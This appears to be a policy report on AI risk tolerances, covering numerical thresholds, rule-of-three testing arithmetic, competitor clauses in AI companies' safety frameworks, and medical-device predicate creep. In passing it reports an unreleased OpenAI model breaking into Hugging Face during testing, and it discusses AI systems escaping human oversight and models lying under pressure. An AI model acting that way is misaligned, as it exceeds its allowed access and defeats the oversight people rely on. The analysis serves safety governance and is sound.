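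They expect a company that commits to a limit in advance to find it harder to persuade itself that the risk is acceptable once it has a finished model. They also expect the limit to help the company spend its safety budget consistently across different dangers and avoid committing too early to particular safeguards, because it can adopt better ones later without changing the limit.

Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable and that a fixed limit gives companies a reason to produce artificially low ones. That incentive undercuts the first benefit. If a company both sets the limit and estimates the risk, wishful thinking can distort the estimate instead of the limit, so the limit will restrain the company only if outsiders can check the estimate. Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions without dictating them.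 They also think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to choose the level, because the choice involves weighing harms against benefits, deciding how much safety measures may cost and deciding how to handle uncertainty about all of these.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) applies practices from aviation, nuclear power and banking to AI. It starts with a maximum acceptable risk, stated as a probability and a severity of harm. An AI company then pairs each measure of danger with a measure of protection. For example, if a model scores above a certain level on a test of virology skills, its safeguards must block a certain share of misuse attempts. The company must show, by modelling the risk and leaving a safety margin, why each pair keeps the remaining risk below the maximum. If it can't achieve the required protection, it must pause development or deployment.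 Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) later used this framework to grade AI companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

Stelling and colleagues argue for stating the maximum openly because outsiders can't examine a tolerance that a company leaves implicit in its choice of safeguards, and can't easily tell when the company starts to accept more risk.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) suggests thresholds for eight kinds of risk, from biological weapons to discrimination. It recommends aiming for thresholds that are "good, not perfect" while data are scarce. The Concorde calculation gives some support to that advice, since a rough limit lasted half a century once regulators had combined it with good engineering rules. It gives much weaker support to using a rough limit on its own.

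### What companies have published

Companies often publish a severity cut-off alongside their capability thresholds. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, treats a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's April 2025 framework is concerned with larger harms, namely thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

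Neither cut-off includes a numerical probability. A model with a one-in-ten chance of causing a 60-death disaster and a model with a one-in-ten-million chance are on the same side of California's cut-off. The cut-off determines which harms a company has to consider, but the company still has to decide what probability of such a harm is acceptable.

xAI's framework of August 2025 did contain numerical limits for release. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological or chemical weapons. It also had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Both limits applied to test results, and a model that lied in 49% of the MASK questions would have passed.

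An earlier draft of the framework included specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyberattack skills, and the final version in August left them out. The thresholds were absolute in form, but xAI could remove them at any time.

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria in December 2025. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. On their scale, 25% means a framework partially addresses a point, with few details. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached, even a qualitative one. No company published probability or severity scores for the harmful scenarios it had considered.

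Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. On the analysis and evaluation of risk, which includes tolerances, it would have scored only 39%, the lowest of the four areas assessed. Companies could improve their governance a good deal by adopting each other's practices, but none of them has a good risk tolerance for the others to copy.

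These grades have three limitations. SaferAI graded the companies against a scheme that its own researchers helped write, and that Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. SaferAI assessed what companies had written down, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly, and a company that clearly stated a dangerously high tolerance could score well. Anthropic also replaced its framework in February 2026, after the assessment closed. The first two limitations do little to weaken the finding on tolerances, because anyone can check whether a framework states a maximum.

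### From deaths per year to a failure rate

A risk tolerance helps a tester only if somebody can translate it into a test result. Suppose a regulator applied the NRC's 0.1% rule to a chatbot that gives medical advice. Every figure below except the 0.1% is invented.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existing risk | Accidents kill 5 people in 10,000 a year | 0.0005 per person |
| Tolerance | The chatbot may add 0.1% to that risk | 5 in 10 million per user |
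| Users | 50 million people use it | 25 deaths a year |
| Exposure | Each user asks 4 questions a year to which a bad answer could be fatal | 200 million dangerous questions |
| Consequence | 1 bad answer in 10,000 leads to a death | 20,000 deaths if every answer were bad |

The permitted failure rate is the number of tolerable deaths divided by the number that would occur if every answer were bad:

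25 ÷ 20,000 = 0.125%

The chatbot is therefore allowed to give a bad answer to 1 in 800 dangerous questions, or 0.125%. This figure is less precise than it looks, because the last assumption is close to a guess. It depends on how many people act on the advice and how many of those get help in time, and no chatbot test measures it. If 1 bad answer in 1,000 leads to a death, the permitted rate falls tenfold to 0.0125%. If 1 in 100,000 does, the rate rises tenfold to 1.25%.

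It also matters whether the tolerance limits the risk to each user or the total number of deaths. If the number of users doubles, a limit on the risk to each user leaves the permitted failure rate at 0.125%, and the tolerable number of deaths doubles to 50. A cap of 25 total deaths would instead halve the permitted rate. The NRC's advisers noticed that its cancer goal protects an individual, because it does not depend on how many people live near the plant. For a product that can gain tens of millions of users in months, the choice between an individual limit and a total one could matter more than the exact percentage.

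The translation also counts every death that follows a bad answer as added risk. Some of the users who died would otherwise have followed equally bad advice from a website or a friend, and good answers will save other users. To find the net effect, a regulator would have to estimate both.

### How many clean tests does it take?

To check whether the chatbot meets the 0.125% limit, a tester might ask it many dangerous questions and count the bad answers. Even if there are none, the true rate could be above zero, because the tester may have been lucky.

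Suppose the true failure rate is p and the tester runs n independent tests. The chance of passing one test is 1 − p, so the chance of passing all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. The equation then becomes np ≈ 3, or:

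p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n, so a tester who sees one needs over 50% more tests to reach the same bound as with no failures.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (1 in 20) | 60 | 95 |
| 0.125% | 2,400 | 3,800 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |
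| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion |

A well-funded tester can manage 3,000 tests, and a computer can produce 3 million responses, but judging them is harder. If an automated evaluator wrongly flags 2% of safe responses, it will raise 60,000 false alarms in 3 million tests of a model whose responses are all safe. People will have to check every one before anybody can conclude that the run contained no unsafe responses.

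The tests must also be independent. If a tester makes 3,000 prompts by rewording 100 questions, and the model always treats the rewordings alike, the tester has in effect run only 100 tests. The upper bound is then 3% instead of 0.1%. Even 3,000 different questions support a conclusion only about questions of that kind. The bound doesn't apply to an attacker who keeps changing a prompt until it works, because the attacker isn't drawing prompts at random from the tester's list.

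Testing alone can't confirm that an aircraft system fails only once in a billion flight-hours, since that would take 3 billion flight-hours without a failure. The FAA therefore accepts calculations that combine the failure rates of separate parts, but warns that engineers must check whether those failures are independent. For complex systems, where exhaustive testing may be impossible, it relies on a disciplined design process to reduce errors. AI developers have no comparable catalogue of parts with known failure rates, so they have less evidence to rely on when testing isn't enough.

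### Can anyone estimate the risk of a catastrophe?

The medical chatbot's harms are common enough to measure, but nobody has data on how often an AI system helps someone start a pandemic. Critics of numerical tolerances object that comparing a guess with a limit produces only false precision.

The problem becomes worse as the harm grows, because a consistent tolerance requires a lower probability for a larger harm. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a paper about the possible dangers of physics experiments, starts from British limits on radioactive waste, which allow at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing about five people. For an event that would kill everyone, the same number of expected deaths corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. The paper argues that the limit for a global catastrophe should be far lower than this, since people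 are especially averse to very large disasters. No test or model of an AI system could show that it meets such a limit, so a regulator who took the figure literally would have to ban anything with a conceivable route to human extinction.

Nuclear regulators faced a milder form of this objection. In 1987 the NRC's advisers admitted to "a fundamental inability to accurately predict and calculate precise values of risk", which they blamed on patchy data, poorly understood physics and inevitably incomplete analyses. They still favoured numerical goals because they thought engineers and officials would make more balanced and consistent decisions with goals and imperfect calculations than without them, so long as they left a margin for error.

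That reply is reasonable for reactors, but it doesn't fully carry over to AI. The NRC left sabotage out of its 1983 safety goals because it saw no basis for measuring the risk. The FAA says it is not currently feasible to estimate the probability of errors by flight crews and maintenance workers. Both regulators used numerical targets only for equipment and handled people's behaviour by other means. The scenarios that most worry AI companies include terrorists and criminals deliberately misusing a model, which is the kind of risk that the nuclear goals excluded.

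Quantitative risk modelling, as in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, tries to deal with this by estimating each step of a scenario separately. An invented example shows how that might help:

- Ten groups a year try to use a model to build a weapon.
- One in ten gets past the safeguards.
- For one in a hundred of those, the model's help turns a failed attack into a successful one.

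Multiplying the three figures gives 0.01 extra attacks a year, or one a century. Suppose each figure could be three times too high or three times too low. If all three are wrong in the same direction, the true rate could be anywhere from one attack in 2,700 years to about one in four years. The estimate is very imprecise by engineering standards, but it may be good enough for a decision. If the tolerance is one attack in 10,000 years, even the lowest rate in that range exceeds it, and the developer needs better safeguards before releasing the model.

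If the tolerance is one attack a century, the range includes values above and below it, so the estimate doesn't show whether the limit is met. The NRC handled this problem by comparing the limit with the mean of the possible values, which gives weight to the high ones. Suppose the lowest, middle and highest figures in the example are equally likely. Their mean is about 0.09 attacks a year, nine times the middle estimate and well over the limit. Under this rule, uncertainty counts against the developer, who can improve the result by gathering evidence as well as by adding safeguards. The rule also makes the result depend heavily on the worst case included in the model, so supporters and opponents of a release will argue about what that case should be.

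Regulators can also set limits on the individual steps. In 1980 the NRC's advisers doubted that anyone could show with great confidence that a large-scale fuel melt was much rarer than one in 10,000 reactor-years, given earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures. They therefore proposed one limit on the frequency of a melt and another on the chance that a melt would release a large amount of radiation, so that a plant could not rely entirely on preventing accidents. Campos and colleagues' scheme pairs its thresholds in a similar way. It is easier for an outsider to check whether safeguards stop 99% of attempted misuse than whether a model will cause fewer than one disaster in 10,000 years.

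None of these methods counts scenarios that nobody has thought of, so a total built from known scenarios will tend to be too low. A company that compares its total with a tolerance needs to leave a margin for the missing scenarios. Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 companies at 10% or less on their plans to discover new kinds of risk.

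## Does it matter that a competitor's model is already as dangerous?

A company that can't show that its model falls below a fixed limit can still argue that releasing it would change little, because a competitor's model is already as dangerous. Anthropic used a version of this argument to defend Fable 5. At least six AI companies have written some form of it into their safety frameworks, the policies in which they set out the safeguards a model needs. In steps, it goes:

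1. A rival has released a model that is as capable as the company's own but has weaker safeguards.
2. Anyone who wants to do harm can use the rival's model.
3. If the company weakens its own safeguards, it will therefore add little risk.
4. A company may weaken its safeguards when doing so adds little risk.
5. The company may therefore weaken its safeguards.

The first three steps are factual claims that somebody could, in principle, check. The fourth is a judgement about responsibility, and it can be wrong even if the first three are right.

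### What the frameworks allow

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the most detailed clause. It covers models with "High" capability, which significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, and "Critical" capability, which creates a new kind of danger. If a rival develops or releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of its own models in the same field, on four conditions:

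- OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the rival has done this.
- It must judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, and release evidence that they are.

The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it still allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards a lot. If a rival's safeguards stopped 40% of attempts at misuse and OpenAI's stopped 95%, OpenAI could drop to 41% and still meet the condition. Only the second condition would rule that out, and the framework doesn't define what counts as a meaningful increase.

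A rival's model can also affect OpenAI's decisions without this clause. The company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, advises on whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release. It considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models, judged from "any public evidence" of their safeguards. The four conditions don't apply to this ordinary review, so a competitor's release could help an OpenAI model pass on weaker evidence than the clause demands. OpenAI would not have to announce that it had lowered its requirements, though it does promise to publish its reasoning for major releases, which might reveal the comparison.

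OpenAI was still applying the framework in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* classified Astra as the company's first model with Critical capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published that May to meet Californian and European legal requirements, did not replace the older framework. However, the competitor clause may not last. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had decided the older framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing.

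Meta, Microsoft and Amazon make the comparison earlier, when deciding whether a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. Williams and colleagues collected the relevant passages as they stood in October 2025. Under its framework, Meta assesses whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and a model reaches the critical threshold only if the catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". If Meta and a rival each had a model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, neither would be critical under a literal reading of the test, because the attack could go ahead with the other one, although either would be critical if it were the only one. It is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

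Microsoft considers how much a model adds to the tools already available, including open-weight models. Amazon asks whether a model helps an attacker more than "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search", which might include other models. A company that makes the comparison at this stage never has to announce that it is weakening its safeguards, because the model doesn't trigger the stronger ones.

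Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, didn't mention competitors' conduct. The February 2025 version made the company's adoption of its own protocols depend partly on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind removed that line in September 2025, but the new version still refers to "certain mitigations whose social value is significantly reduced if not broadly applied". It also allows weaker security for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security. The competitor argument is most convincing here, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when an equally capable one is free to download.

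### Anthropic's change of starting point

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first such framework, has had a competitor clause since its publication in 2023. The clause began as an emergency exception and is now part of the policy's basic structure.

| Version | Conduct by rivals that matters | What Anthropic may or will do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe | Loosen its restrictions, but only in consultation with governments |
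| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to February 2026) | Another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its safeguards, acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| 3.0 onwards (since February 2026) | Other developers adopt stronger safeguards | Adopt stronger safeguards too |

The second version justified weaker safeguards by saying that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small", which is almost word for word step 3 of the argument. Yet Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which contained this clause, began by calling the policy a public promise not to train or release models "capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund, who also worked on the October 2025 brief, write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the exception was in a footnote and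 that many readers took the commitment to be binding. They fault Anthropic for not correcting that impression. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the new policy, concedes that readers could easily get that impression, but stresses that Anthropic had always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped the implied promise to pause if the company couldn't keep risk at an acceptable level. It separated the safeguards Anthropic will maintain whatever its rivals do from those Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. Version 3.4 (July 2026) keeps that division. For models that could help a novice make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic commits unilaterally to at least its existing safeguards, which include filters on harmful requests and controls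 on access. It now lists protecting a model's weights from theft by a hostile state only as an industry recommendation, and writes that it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations unilaterally.

This reverses the effect of uncertainty about competitors. Under version 2, Anthropic started from strong planned safeguards and could weaken them if rivals had weaker ones, so it would keep the strong safeguards if it couldn't tell what rivals were doing. Under version 3, it starts from a lower level and stays there if it can't tell. It adopts the stronger safeguards if it is confident that relevant rivals are doing the same or, as Williams and Freund describe it, if it has a clear lead.

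Two other provisions have the opposite effect. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and it can match them at a similar cost. If it justifies going ahead partly by comparing its risk with other developers' risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report that makes the case. Anthropic did not weaken any safeguards already in use when it introduced version 3.0.

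### Can a company tell that its rival's model is worse?

To establish the first premise, a company has to find out what a competitor's model can do and how well the competitor has protected it. Williams and colleagues note that none of the frameworks explains how to do this.

A company can struggle to tell how dangerous even its own model is. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards although it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Anthropic could run any test it liked on Opus 4, but a rival would have had to rely on the public product and whatever Anthropic had published.

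Mistakes about a rival's model are also likely to make weaker safeguards seem justified. Developers advertise what their models can do, sometimes with exaggeration, and keep some of their safeguards confidential, so a company that relies on public information will tend to overestimate a rival's abilities and underestimate its protections. Commercial pressure makes both mistakes more tempting.

Testing a rival's product doesn't fully show how safe it is. OpenAI's framework, for example, accepts monitoring as a safeguard, on the reasoning that a developer can catch a malicious user after the model has given some help but before the user has done unacceptable harm. A competitor that got a dangerous answer through a test account wouldn't learn how soon the developer would have closed a real attacker's account. Developers can also achieve the same protection in different ways, so a missing filter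 doesn't prove that a model is less safe.

Companies could get better evidence by testing each other's models with the owner's cooperation, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. But Williams and colleagues point out that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well even their own safeguards work. Until companies have them, OpenAI would struggle to honestly meet its requirement to "rigorously confirm" a rival's weakness.

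### Would an attacker switch models?

The second premise is about people who want to cause harm. They might not know that another model would help them, particularly if nobody has publicised its dangerous abilities. They might also find the other model hard to use. A model with open weights may need expensive hardware and some technical skill, while a commercial chatbot needs only a browser. Williams and colleagues think switching is probably easy in most cases, but not all.

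A simple formula shows how much this matters:

extra people helped = people seeking harm × share who stay with the company's model × fall in the share that its safeguards stop

Suppose 1,000 people want help with a cyberattack, and 700 of them get it from a rival's unprotected model. The other 300 use the company's model, whose safeguards stop 90% of them, so 30 get help and the total is 730. If the company weakens its safeguards so that they stop only 50%, 150 of the 300 get help and the total rises to 850. That is 120 more people, an increase of 16%, even though most of the attackers were already using the rival's model.

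If only 100 people had stayed, the same change would have helped 40 more, an increase of about 4%. If everyone had switched, it would have helped no additional people. The argument is therefore fairly strong when the rival's model is famous, free and easy to run, and it weakens as those conditions fail. A company that relies on it needs to estimate how many attackers would stay, but no framework requires this.

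The formula also assumes that attackers who have switched gain nothing from the company's model. Williams and colleagues consider this unlikely, because models have different strengths. They cite research by Jones and colleagues on how attackers can combine models to do more harm than they could with any one of them. An attacker might use a poorly protected model to plan an operation and a model that is better at programming to write the code. Weakening the second model's safeguards would then also help some of the 700 who had already switched.

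### Harms that don't depend on anyone switching

When a harm is one that users don't seek out, the existence of a more dangerous product elsewhere has almost no bearing on how much risk a company adds. Nobody looks for a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, so a company that weakens its safeguards against accidents exposes its users to bad advice they would not have gotten from a rival instead. Williams and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the delusions that some people develop while using chatbots.

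The same is true of loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human oversight. Williams and colleagues give an example in which one risky model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, and a second could double the probability. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one event occurs is:

1 − (0.99 × 0.99) = 1.99%

The total is slightly below 2% because there is a 0.01% chance that both models escape, which simple addition would count twice.

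The company is deciding how well to protect its own model, so the useful comparison is between the total risk before and after it changes its safeguards. Suppose good safeguards would keep its model's risk at 0.1%, while the rival's is 1%, for a combined risk of about 1.1%. If the company weakens its safeguards to the rival's level, the combined risk rises to 1.99%, an increase of about four-fifths.

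Assuming that the two models' risks are independent could overstate or understate the risk the second model adds. Developers build their models with similar technology, so two models might fail for the same reason. If they would fail in exactly the same circumstances, the combined risk would stay at 1%, and the second model would add nothing. But escaped models might also make each other more dangerous, for example by exchanging code or strategies, and two could then do far more harm than one. Nobody has measured either effect well, so there is little basis for concluding that the added risk is small.

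### When nobody's contribution looks large

Suppose a company gets all the facts right and its own contribution really is small. Step 4 would then allow it to weaken its safeguards. An extreme example shows why that may still be a mistake.

Suppose three developers are each 80% likely to build an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. The first to succeed determines what happens, and each developer's system has a 10% chance of being safe. The probability of catastrophe is therefore 0.9 times the probability that at least one developer succeeds.

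| Developers | Chance that at least one succeeds | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

Each of the three developers can truthfully say that its withdrawal would lower the risk by only 2.88 percentage points, because the other two would carry on. These three reductions add up to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the total risk, but if all three withdrew together, the risk would be zero. A regulator who asked each developer about its marginal risk would get three accurate and reassuring answers even though disaster is almost certain.

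The effect nearly disappears when the risks are small. With two independent risks of 1%, each developer contributes 0.99 percentage points, which together make up 1.98 of the total 1.99. So if the dangers are independent, a developer's contribution falls far below the risk it would pose alone only when its rivals are already extremely dangerous, which makes a small contribution awkward to use as evidence of safety.

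Courts have met this problem in cases about asbestos. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, none of which protects its workers. Exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each company can correctly argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway because of the other four. If courts required proof that the worker would have stayed healthy without one company's conduct, all five would escape liability. Some jurisdictions therefore drop that requirement when several parties contribute to a harm, and hold each company responsible for failing to protect its workers.

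Meta's "uniquely enable" test has the same structure as the rule that those courts abandoned. The analogy is imperfect, because the mines harmed their own employees directly, whereas a terrorist who misuses a model makes a separate decision to attack. It fits better when several models contribute to one person's injury, as in Williams and colleagues' example of people generating intimate images of someone without consent. They don't offer a full legal analysis, but they argue that a developer will find it hard to call the harm unforeseeable if it adopted a safeguard and later removed it because of a competitor. The public acknowledgement that OpenAI's clause requires could become evidence against the company.

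Other industries rarely accept step 4. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport regulators do compare new systems with existing ones under the GAMAB principle, from the French for "globally at least as good", but they do so to stop a new system from being more dangerous than the state of the art. The competitor clauses instead let a developer use a less safe product as a reason to become less safe itself.

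Biological research is a closer parallel to the AI companies' reasoning. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may seem to add little risk, while work with a new pathogen would need a stronger justification. But those laboratories operate under strict outside supervision. And if one laboratory had a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, few people would let it continue just because another laboratory was equally careless.

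### The case against acting alone

The best defence of the AI companies is that a developer with stronger safeguards than its rivals pays the full cost of them, but the public gets little protection if attackers can simply use a rival's model. That cost can be high. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models adds roughly 20% to the computing they need, so a rival without it can do about a fifth more work on the same hardware.

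In its argument for version 3 of its policy, Anthropic writes that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research at the leading edge. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that he saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

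Under version 2, Anthropic had to claim that weaker safeguards would add little risk. Under version 3, it can accept that its models add significant risk and still go ahead, because it expects the world to be worse off if it falls behind. This argument avoids the problems with switching and small contributions, but it depends on a forecast about the whole industry, which is harder to check than a claim about one rival's model. Anthropic acknowledged in its July 2026 policy that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

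Williams and colleagues have almost the opposite worry, that if companies may match a weaker competitor, the least responsible developer will set the standard for everyone. One defection could then lead many companies to weaken their safeguards at once, or small increases in risk could accumulate more gradually. Anthropic also fears the influence of the most careless developer, but it expects a careful company to lose influence by holding out alone.

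The disagreement depends largely on how much a leading developer's example influences its rivals, and there is some evidence of such influence. Anthropic published its framework first, and Williams and Freund report that 11 other companies later adopted similar ones, which served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. This supports Anthropic's claim that having a careful company among the leaders is useful. It also suggests that if Anthropic loosens its commitments, others could do the same, and Williams and Freund worry that some will use version 3 as an excuse to weaken theirs without adding anything in return.

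They still prefer the new policy, on balance, to a promise that Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept. Under the old policy, Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger costly safeguards or a pause. If it had used the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. Version 3 reduces both incentives by letting the company admit that a risk is high and continue anyway. This makes Anthropic's reports more believable, but it also removes the main consequence of an unfavourable report.

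The remedy depends on why developers keep going. If each would gain by continuing even after the others had stopped, an agreement to stop would need penalties for cheating. But a developer that believed its own project had a 72% chance of killing everyone would have little to gain from continuing alone, and might stop if it could be sure that its rivals would too. In this second situation, which game theorists call a stag hunt, developers mainly need a reliable way to check on one another. Anthropic's conditional commitments suit a stag hunt, but if every company waits for proof that the others have adopted stronger safeguards, none will adopt them.

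Anthropic writes that the best solution is probably for third parties to oversee all the leading developers and decide whether their safety arguments are good enough. Williams and Freund agree that the collective problem is real, and conclude that Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has so far.

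## What happens to each threshold when the whole industry changes?

If most AI models become safer or more dangerous at about the same time, a model can start passing or failing a relative threshold without changing. To see how large this effect can be, suppose the three invented chatbots still break the rules in 0.4% (A), 2% (B) and 7% (C) of their responses, and only the reference model changes.

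If the reference model's violation rate rises from 2% to 6%, C's ratio falls from 3.5 to about 1.2, and its grade on AILuminate's scale rises from Poor to Good. If the reference rate instead falls to 0.5%, B's ratio rises from 1 to 4, and its grade drops from Good to Poor.

| Model | Reference worsens to 6% | Reference stays at 2% | Reference improves to 0.5% | Absolute limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
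| A (0.4%) | Very Good (ratio 0.07) | Very Good (0.2) | Good (0.8) | Passes every time |
| B (2%) | Very Good (0.33) | Good (1.0) | Poor (4.0) | Fails every time |
| C (7%) | Good (1.2) | Poor (3.5) | Poor (14) | Fails every time |

There is a case for failing B when the reference improves. If other developers have reached 0.5%, B's developer could probably do better too, and a limit set when 2% was typical gives it no reason to try. C's better grade is much harder to defend. Its users get exactly as many harmful responses as before, and its grade improved only because the model it is measured against got worse.

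If every model's violation rate rises by the same factor, the grades don't change, so a buyer who looks only at the grades can't tell that the models have become less safe. Suppose all the rates triple, so that A is at 1.2%, B and the reference are at 6%, and C is at 21%. Every ratio is the same as before, so A is still Very Good even though it now exceeds the 1% limit.

### How small increases add up

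A rule that compares each model with the one before it can let risk build up even if everybody obeys it. This would happen if each release could be up to 1.4 times as risky as the last and developers used the whole allowance every time.

| Release | Violation rate | Ratio to previous release | Ratio to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0% | n/a | 1.0 |
| First | 2.8% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Second | 3.9% | 1.4 | 2.0 |
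| Third | 5.5% | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Fourth | 7.7% | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| Fifth | 10.8% | 1.4 | 5.4 |

After n releases, the risk is the original risk multiplied by 1.4ⁿ. A smaller allowance only slows the growth. At 1.1 times per release, the risk more than doubles after eight releases. If the rule compared every release with the original model, an allowance of 1.4 would permanently cap the rate at 2.8%, and the second release would fail.

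This is the arithmetic behind what the Frontier Model Forum calls risk creep and Williams and colleagues call a "boiling frog" effect. It is a worst case, because developers sometimes make their models safer. A release that cut the risk by 30% would more than cancel one that raised it by 40%, since 0.7 × 1.4 is 0.98. The calculation shows that creep is possible under such a rule, but finding out how often it happens takes evidence. AI is too new to provide much evidence, but medical regulators have compared new products with earlier ones for decades.

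### Medical devices and their ancestors

In the US, a manufacturer can bring a medical device to market through the 510(k) route, named after a section of the law, by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier device, called its predicate. The new device must have the same intended use, and either the same technology or evidence that it is as safe and effective. *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), an Institute of Medicine review that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requested, reports that thousands of devices a year take this route, about a third of all those that enter the market. Most other devices need no review beforehand. About 1% go through premarket approval, in which the manufacturer must give reasonable assurance that the device itself is safe and effective.

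When Congress created the route in 1976, the predicate had to be a device already on sale at that time. A 1990 law also allowed comparison with devices that had reached the market since 1976, so the baseline could change as new devices came out.

Neither anchor had been shown to be safe. The Institute of Medicine found that nobody had ever systematically assessed the individual pre-1976 devices from which all later comparisons descend. It concluded that the clearance route could not become a real evaluation of safety as long as the standard was equivalence to any previously cleared device. The US Supreme Court had made the same point in 1996, when it described the process as "focused on equivalence, not safety" (quoted in *Harmonizing Safety and Speed*, 2024).

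The FDA also rarely decides that a new device is too different from its predicate. In fiscal years 2005 to 2007, about 15% of the submissions it ruled on for moderate- and high-risk devices involved new technology, and it found 99.5% of those equivalent.

Over several rounds, a device can end up with little in common with its ancestors. Researchers call this predicate creep. *Left to Their Own Devices* traces one case to 1995, when the FDA cleared a kit that tested for illicit drugs. In 2005 the FDA accepted the kit as a predicate for software that helps diagnose autoimmune disorders, and in 2008 it accepted that software as a predicate for a test that identifies where a patient's cancer began. All three used a computer to compare a sample with a database, but a kit's success at detecting drugs is almost no evidence that a test can identify a tumour.

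*Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) looks for creep in the family tree of the Da Vinci Si, a surgical robot. The tree contains 50 devices in 15 of the FDA's product categories, including laparoscopes, freezing equipment and operating tables. The paper treats the appearance of a new category as a sign of creep. This is a quick way to search a large tree, but it detects changes in technology, and the new technology may be safer than the old.

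#### The metal-on-metal hip

The best-known failure is DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. Within five years of surgery, about 13% of patients in the registry for England and Wales needed another operation to repair or replace it, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the hip worldwide in 2010. By then, according to *Living with a recalled implant*, about 93,000 people had received the ASR XL or a related version.

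Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced the hip's ancestry in a 2013 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, quoted in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2018). They found 95 devices going back more than five decades. DePuy had claimed equivalence to different predicates for different features, and no earlier device had combined all those features. The ancestry led back to three metal hips from before 1976. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) reports that surgeons had long since stopped using all three because patients so often needed repeat operations.

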